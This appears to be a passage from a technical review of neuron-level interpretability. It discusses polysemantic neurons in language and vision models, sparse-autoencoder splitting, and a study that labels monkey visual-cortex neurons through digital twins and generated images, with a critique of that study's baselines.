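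Goodfire answered some of this with a technical paper on language models, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The paper traces what makes a neuron fire and groups its activations by cause. This is a more reliable way to count a neuron's meanings than checking whether the inputs look alike. Agents write the descriptions, and the tests include predicting activations from a description and writing new inputs to match it. The paper also uses random directions as a baseline, much as Bau and colleagues used mixtures of neurons in 2017. According to *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), the main result is that most neurons have a single grouping of contexts and reasons.

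The same summary reports that removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. This suggests that very weak activations matter less than Oikarinen and Weng's measurements in ResNet-50 indicated, though the models and measures differ. Exemplars are still not sufficient. The invented neuron's dogs and trains together make up the top 4.4 per cent of its dataset, so both would survive the cut if it applied to each neuron separately. One of the paper's examples is a neuron for "Colorado" with a rare second mode for "Tornado".

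*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to a language model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct seemed to respond to two unrelated subjects, a password-cracking tool and the author of a Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", which is the author's name and the first word of the tool's name, John the Ripper. An automated description of the neuron's activations did not mention John. In the cases sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

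This suggests another test for 4e:55. If the network uses the V shape, later neurons should respond to the signal in much the same way whether it came from a cat or a car. If some use it only alongside whiskers and others only alongside headlights, "V shape" could still be the right label, but the neuron would be part of two different computations.

### Splitting neurons into simpler features

A sparse autoencoder is another way to handle mixtures, because each of its features may need only a simple label. Gorton (2024) trained such autoencoders on five early layers of InceptionV1, each with two to eight times as many features as its layer had neurons. Gorton found that some neurons that were uninterpretable on their own contributed to interpretable features, and that some polysemantic neurons split into simpler features.

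This need not contradict Cammarata's argument that researchers can study neurons directly without first untangling them, because a neuron can split into simpler features without being an arbitrary mixture. An autoencoder with enough features might divide a V-shape neuron into one feature for Vs on cats and another for Vs on cars. Something similar happened in Cammarata's larger networks, where several specific car neurons took the place of a general one. The split would be evidence against his view if the new features had nothing in common, for example if one responded to cats with no V in view.

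Gorton's study does not test 4e:55, because the five layers it covers all come before layer 4e. Those layers do include neurons of the kind that *Curve Detectors* had examined for hidden functions. In that paper, Cammarata and colleagues argued that weak responses to edges and angles were a natural by-product of how the network detects curves. They concluded that any second function would have to be rare, which is a more careful claim than saying there was none.

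Neurons can be labelled directly, while an autoencoder needs extra training, only approximates the layer, and produces several times as many features to label. But a short label is more likely to be adequate for a feature than for a neuron. An agent could start with the neurons and use features only where a neuron's label keeps failing on new images.

### Digital twins of monkey neurons

Neuroscientists also have trouble labelling neurons. Simple formulas describe most neurons well in the primary visual cortex, or V1, where the cortex first processes what the eyes see. They give the angle and spacing of the stripes that a neuron responds to most strongly. Neurons in V4, a later area, respond to combinations of curvature, texture and colour, and no comparable formula exists for them. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary language could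 describe these neurons instead. Their co-author Tamar Rott Shaham had also led the work on MAIA.

Monkeys cannot view a million images, so the researchers used digital twins, which are neural networks trained to predict how strongly each recorded neuron fires for a given image. The training data came from monkeys that viewed natural images while holding their gaze still. A trained twin can replace the target model in a labelling program. The study covered 438 neurons in V1, with greyscale images, and 205 in V4, with colour images.

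The procedure for each neuron is as follows:

1. The twin predicts the neuron's response to 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, and a program keeps the 15 with the highest responses and the 15 with the lowest.
2. Gemini 3.0 Pro, a VLM from Google, writes a detailed caption for each photograph, with colours, textures, lighting and positions.
3. A language model reads the captions of the 15 highest images and writes a label for what activates the neuron. It does the same with the 15 lowest for what suppresses it.
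4. A language model turns each label into several prompts, and Imagen 4.0, a text-to-image model, generates the pictures.
5. A program rotates, resizes and shifts each picture to find the version with the highest or lowest predicted response.

Step 5 is necessary because a neuron in the visual cortex responds to a small part of the visual field. A label can correctly describe an eye-like shape even when the generated eye is in the wrong place or is the wrong size.

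The researchers labelled suppression only for neurons with a fairly high resting level of activity, because the activity of a nearly silent neuron can't drop much. This left 343 neurons in V1 and 166 in V4. The labels for neurons in artificial vision models in earlier sections cover only activation.

Lad and colleagues describe the process as a closed loop, but the results never go back to the language model. Each label is a single attempt, and the later steps either support it or do not. In this respect the method is closer to one-pass labelling with a test at the end than to MAIA or LINE, which both use activations to generate new labels.

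### Which neurons resisted description

The main measure is the share of neurons whose best generated picture passed a threshold set by the neuron's predicted responses to natural photographs. The last column shows results for random photographs that were rotated, resized and shifted in the same way.

| Area and label | Threshold | Pictures from the label | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4, activating | above 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.8% |
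| V4, activating | above 99th percentile | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| V1, activating | above 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, activating | above 99th percentile | 80.6% | 0.7% |
| V4, suppressing | below 5th percentile | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V4, suppressing | below 1st percentile | 78.9% | 0.0% |
| V1, suppressing | below 5th percentile | 56.6% | 23.5% |
| V1, suppressing | below 1st percentile | 47.8% | 4.0% |

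The labels clearly carry information about the neurons, but the comparison may overstate how much. A random photograph has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding the 95th percentile, and the best of ten has a 40 per cent chance, even without shifting or resizing. The baseline of 8.8 per cent is far lower, so it probably allows fewer tries for random photographs than for the label's pictures. The rows for the 99th percentile are more convincing, since the best of ten unaltered photographs would exceed it only about 10 per cent of the time.

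The thresholds are also lower than the responses to the images that the labels describe. Each label comes from the top 15 of 1.2 million photographs, whereas 60,000 photographs lie above the 95th percentile and 12,000 above the 99th. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that reaching the same tail is a weaker result than matching those 15.

The labels clearly failed only in describing what suppresses V1 neurons. For about 43 per cent of the V1 neurons tested, no picture generated from the label pushed the response below the 5th percentile. The labels that did work were about as effective as those in V4. In both areas, about four-fifths of the neurons whose responses fell below the 10th percentile also had responses below the 1st. The V1 neurons therefore seem to divide into a group whose suppression can be described in words and a group for which the description fails almost completely.

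Lad and colleagues suggest that language may be too coarse for features such as an exact angle or stripe width. This is plausible, but it cannot be the whole reason, because the labels for V1 activation did well even though activation depends on the same kinds of feature. One possibility is that many different patterns suppress a V1 neuron, so 15 images have less in common. Comparing how varied the lowest-response images are in the two groups of neurons could test this.

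The V1 results also served as a check on the method, since neuroscientists already know what these neurons prefer. The labels mentioned edges at particular angles, stripe spacing and contrast, although the prompts supplied no knowledge of neuroscience. But Gemini's training data probably included descriptions of V1, so this is weaker evidence than if the system had no prior information about V1. The pictures generated from the labels are a better check, because a general description of V1 would not include the angle that a particular neuron prefers.

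### From the twin back to the brain

Lad and colleagues also tested whether the labels preserve the relationships between neurons. For each pair of neurons, they measured how similar the responses to their preferred images were, then did the same with the twin's responses to pictures generated from the labels. The two sets of similarities had a correlation of 0.49 in V4 but only 0.25 in V1, while shuffled data almost never exceeded 0.03. The labels thus keep part of what makes V4 neurons alike or different, and considerably less in V1. Activating labels passed the percentile test equally often in both areas, so a label can evidently produce a strong response without capturing much of what distinguishes a neuron from other neurons.

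All of these tests used the twin's predictions. If the twin has learned a false rule about a neuron, the exemplars will follow that rule, the label will describe it, and the tests with generated pictures will confirm it. Generated pictures add a risk because they may differ from the natural photographs the twin was trained on. The direct check would be to show the pictures to a monkey and record from the same neurons.

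Lad and colleagues say their results support the view that single neurons are more interpretable than many researchers have assumed, but don't claim to settle the matter. The results have little bearing on mixed neurons like 4e:55, because a neuron passes if one picture from its label activates it strongly. A neuron that responded to eyes and, somewhat less, to wheels would pass with the label "eyes". One of the V4 neurons responds to eye-like shapes, and the pictures generated for it did not show that background colour makes no difference to it. An agent could look for second meanings without new recordings, because the twin has already ranked 1.2 million photographs for every neuron. The agent could sample from the thousands just below the top 15 and check whether they still fit the label.
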